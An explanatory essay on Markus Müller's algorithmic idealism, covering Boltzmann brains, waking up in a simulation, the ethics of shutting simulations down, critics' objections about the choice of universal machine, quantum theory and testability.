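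To show that the ordinary continuation is more probable, Müller considers two ways for a program to follow a brain. It can search the universe more or less at random, which takes few instructions but has almost no chance of finding x. Or it can search for x itself, which requires the program to contain a full description of x. He concludes that the brain is a probabilistic zombie in both cases.

The arithmetic supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Suppose x has a million bits, and describing the laws of physics, Bob's address and the chance events in his past takes 600,000 bits.

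| Program | Bits needed to produce x | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Bob on his planet | 600,000 | Ordinary life |
| Look in a random place | About 1,016,000 | Disorder |
| Follow Bob until he has a million bits, then find a brain in the same state | Perhaps 600,100 | Disorder |
| Follow Bob until he has a million bits, then print noise | Perhaps 600,030 | Disorder |

The program that follows Bob has about 2^416,000 times the weight of the random search. Enlarging the universe to hold more such brains doesn't narrow this gap, because it adds empty places in the same proportion.

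A program that searches for x has to describe x, but the shortest description may be Bob's own life on the planet. The program then needs only the number of bits at which to switch and an instruction to look for a brain. A program that switches to noise is even shorter and works even if no brains exist. If switching takes 30 extra bits, the chance of disorder is about one in a billion, whatever the universe contains. Müller is right that the number of brains is irrelevant, but Bob's safety margin is a few dozen bits instead of hundreds of thousands, and some universal machines would reverse it.

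If he is right, cosmologists can't reject a model just because it predicts that Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* reached the same conclusion, but only for universes that contain some ordinary observers.

### Waking up in a simulation

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) presented the approach as an answer to "What should you believe you will experience next?" The 2026 version states two general postulates. The first is that a "self state", his new name for an observer state, determines everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment. The second is that a universal method of induction defines an objective likelihood for the next state. The 2019 theory becomes the "bit model", one of several ways to make these postulates precise.

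The paper opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it in a simulated world. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor, a strict physicalist, calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows that his body will die and a computer will run a program. Nobody can find out by asking the simulated person, who will remember the hospital and say that he woke up, whatever happened to the patient. Müller considers it absurd that a person can undergo this procedure and be unable to use physics to predict what he will experience.

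His answer is tentative. The patient might experience the simulated world, but a paradise designed for him would take a long program, which makes the transition unlikely. The payment may also be unnecessary, because the simulated world exists as a mathematical structure whether or not the company runs it. He advises the patient to be hopeful, but the theory doesn't yet provide a probability that would justify this advice.

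Müller also rejects the argument that you are probably simulated if most minds are. As with Boltzmann brains, he relies on induction from your present state rather than on counting minds. He concludes that this induction doesn't favour anything that would reveal a simulation, such as the Moon turning into a laughing face. He sees no real difference between living in an unsimulated world and living in a perfect, isolated simulation of it.

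According to Müller, shutting down an isolated simulation therefore doesn't kill anyone in it. The inhabitants' states are still best explained by the simulated world, so the chances of what they experience next hardly change. The 2019 paper applied this to a worry about an AI that answers questions by simulating trillions of people, some of whom might suffer. If the simulation takes no input from outside, he considers running it no worse than playing a documentary about a war. If the programmers intervene in it or talk to the inhabitants, the programmers' choices become part of the process that best predicts what the inhabitants experience, and cruelty can harm them.

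The argument might seem to excuse ordinary cruelty too, since a world in which Alice beats Bob is also a mathematical structure that exists whatever she does. Müller answers that Alice and Bob share a world, so her actions affect what he is likely to experience. But the theorem about shared worlds holds only in the limit of endless records, and anyone who relied on the theory to justify running a cruel simulation would be risking other people's suffering.

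### The critics and the choice of machine

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen has examined the theory most closely, in a project funded by the research institute FQXi. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) describes how McQueen first built the strongest version of the theory he could, under Müller's supervision, and then raised objections to it. In their joint paper on realism, the two debate the framework and its answer to Boltzmann brains.

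The choice of machine may be the most serious difficulty. Müller admits that a suitable machine can give the next bit almost any probability. He compares this to the loss of determinism in quantum theory, where a physicist can give a photon a 50% chance of passing through a mirror but can't predict what ten photons will do. His theory doesn't fix the probabilities themselves. An observer may choose any machine as long as she keeps it, and a regularity she has seen often enough will become probable whichever one she chose.

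The comparison with photons is imperfect because a physicist can calculate how many trials will make a misleading result as rare as he likes, whereas no number of observations is enough for all machines. For any finite record, some machine still makes a change probable. Every actual observer has a finite record, so the theory, taken literally, predicts nothing about anyone's next moment, including whether it will be like a Boltzmann brain's. Excluding contrived machines would restore the predictions, but Müller himself says that no machine can be the correct one.

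### Losing the common world

Müller's theory is built on one observer's state, and some readers will object that this is solipsism. He answers that all self states exist mathematically, so the theory allows for every possible mind. But the theory includes no fact about how many observers there are, and two people share a world only to the extent that their probabilities agree.

He finds support for this in a 2020 theorem by Bong and colleagues. In their thought experiment, two observers make measurements inside sealed laboratories, and two others outside perform quantum measurements on the laboratories. If quantum theory's predictions hold there, a single probability distribution can cover what all four see only if we give up locality or the assumption that the experimenters' choices are independent of what they measure. Müller would rather give up the idea of a world common to all observers.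 A realist can give up locality instead, as defenders of Bohmian mechanics do.

### Does it recover quantum theory?

The theory uses ordinary probabilities and has no wave function. Müller points out that experiments test quantum theory only through the probabilities of outcomes, and that a computer can calculate these, so an observer could find herself in a quantum world. The theory is therefore compatible with quantum physics, but it doesn't explain why our world is quantum instead of classical.

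Müller's partial explanation involves forgetting. Alice and a distant device each receive a setting, 0 or 1, and each produce a plus or a minus. They win a round if their results differ when both settings are 1, or match otherwise. If the settings are random, classical devices that can't communicate win at most 75% of the time, and quantum devices at most about 85%. In Müller's example, both sides use only classical instructions shared in advance, but in half of the rounds Alice gets no result and her state returns to what it was before the round. She can't notice this, because her future depends only on her state. She remembers only the completed rounds, all of which they win.

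So forgetting could make a classical process look non-classical to the observer inside it. But a 100% success rate is also impossible in quantum theory, and the example doesn't explain why the limit in nature is 85%. The example also requires the observer to forget, which the bit model rules out. Müller called the derivation speculative in 2019, and in 2026 he still describes it as preliminary.

### Could anyone test it?

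If a computer can calculate the probabilities of every experiment's outcomes, the theorems imply that the probabilities for an observer with a long record are the same as in ordinary physics. No laboratory experiment could then distinguish Müller's theory from ordinary physics. Müller says his theory could still fail, for example by implying that the laws of nature fluctuate wildly or that observers should find a classical world. He also counts the theory's prediction of simple laws as evidence for it, because physics just assumes them. That is a fair point in its favour, but Schmidhuber and Finney also derived simple laws from the universal prior, without having to give up the external world.

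He also proposes private tests, in which only the subject learns the result, such as being scanned and simulated, or dying. But someone who woke up in a simulation would have the same memories whether she was the original person or a new person with copied memories, so waking up wouldn't tell her which theory was true. Müller also concedes that anyone who tests the theory by dying might forget in the process what the test was about.
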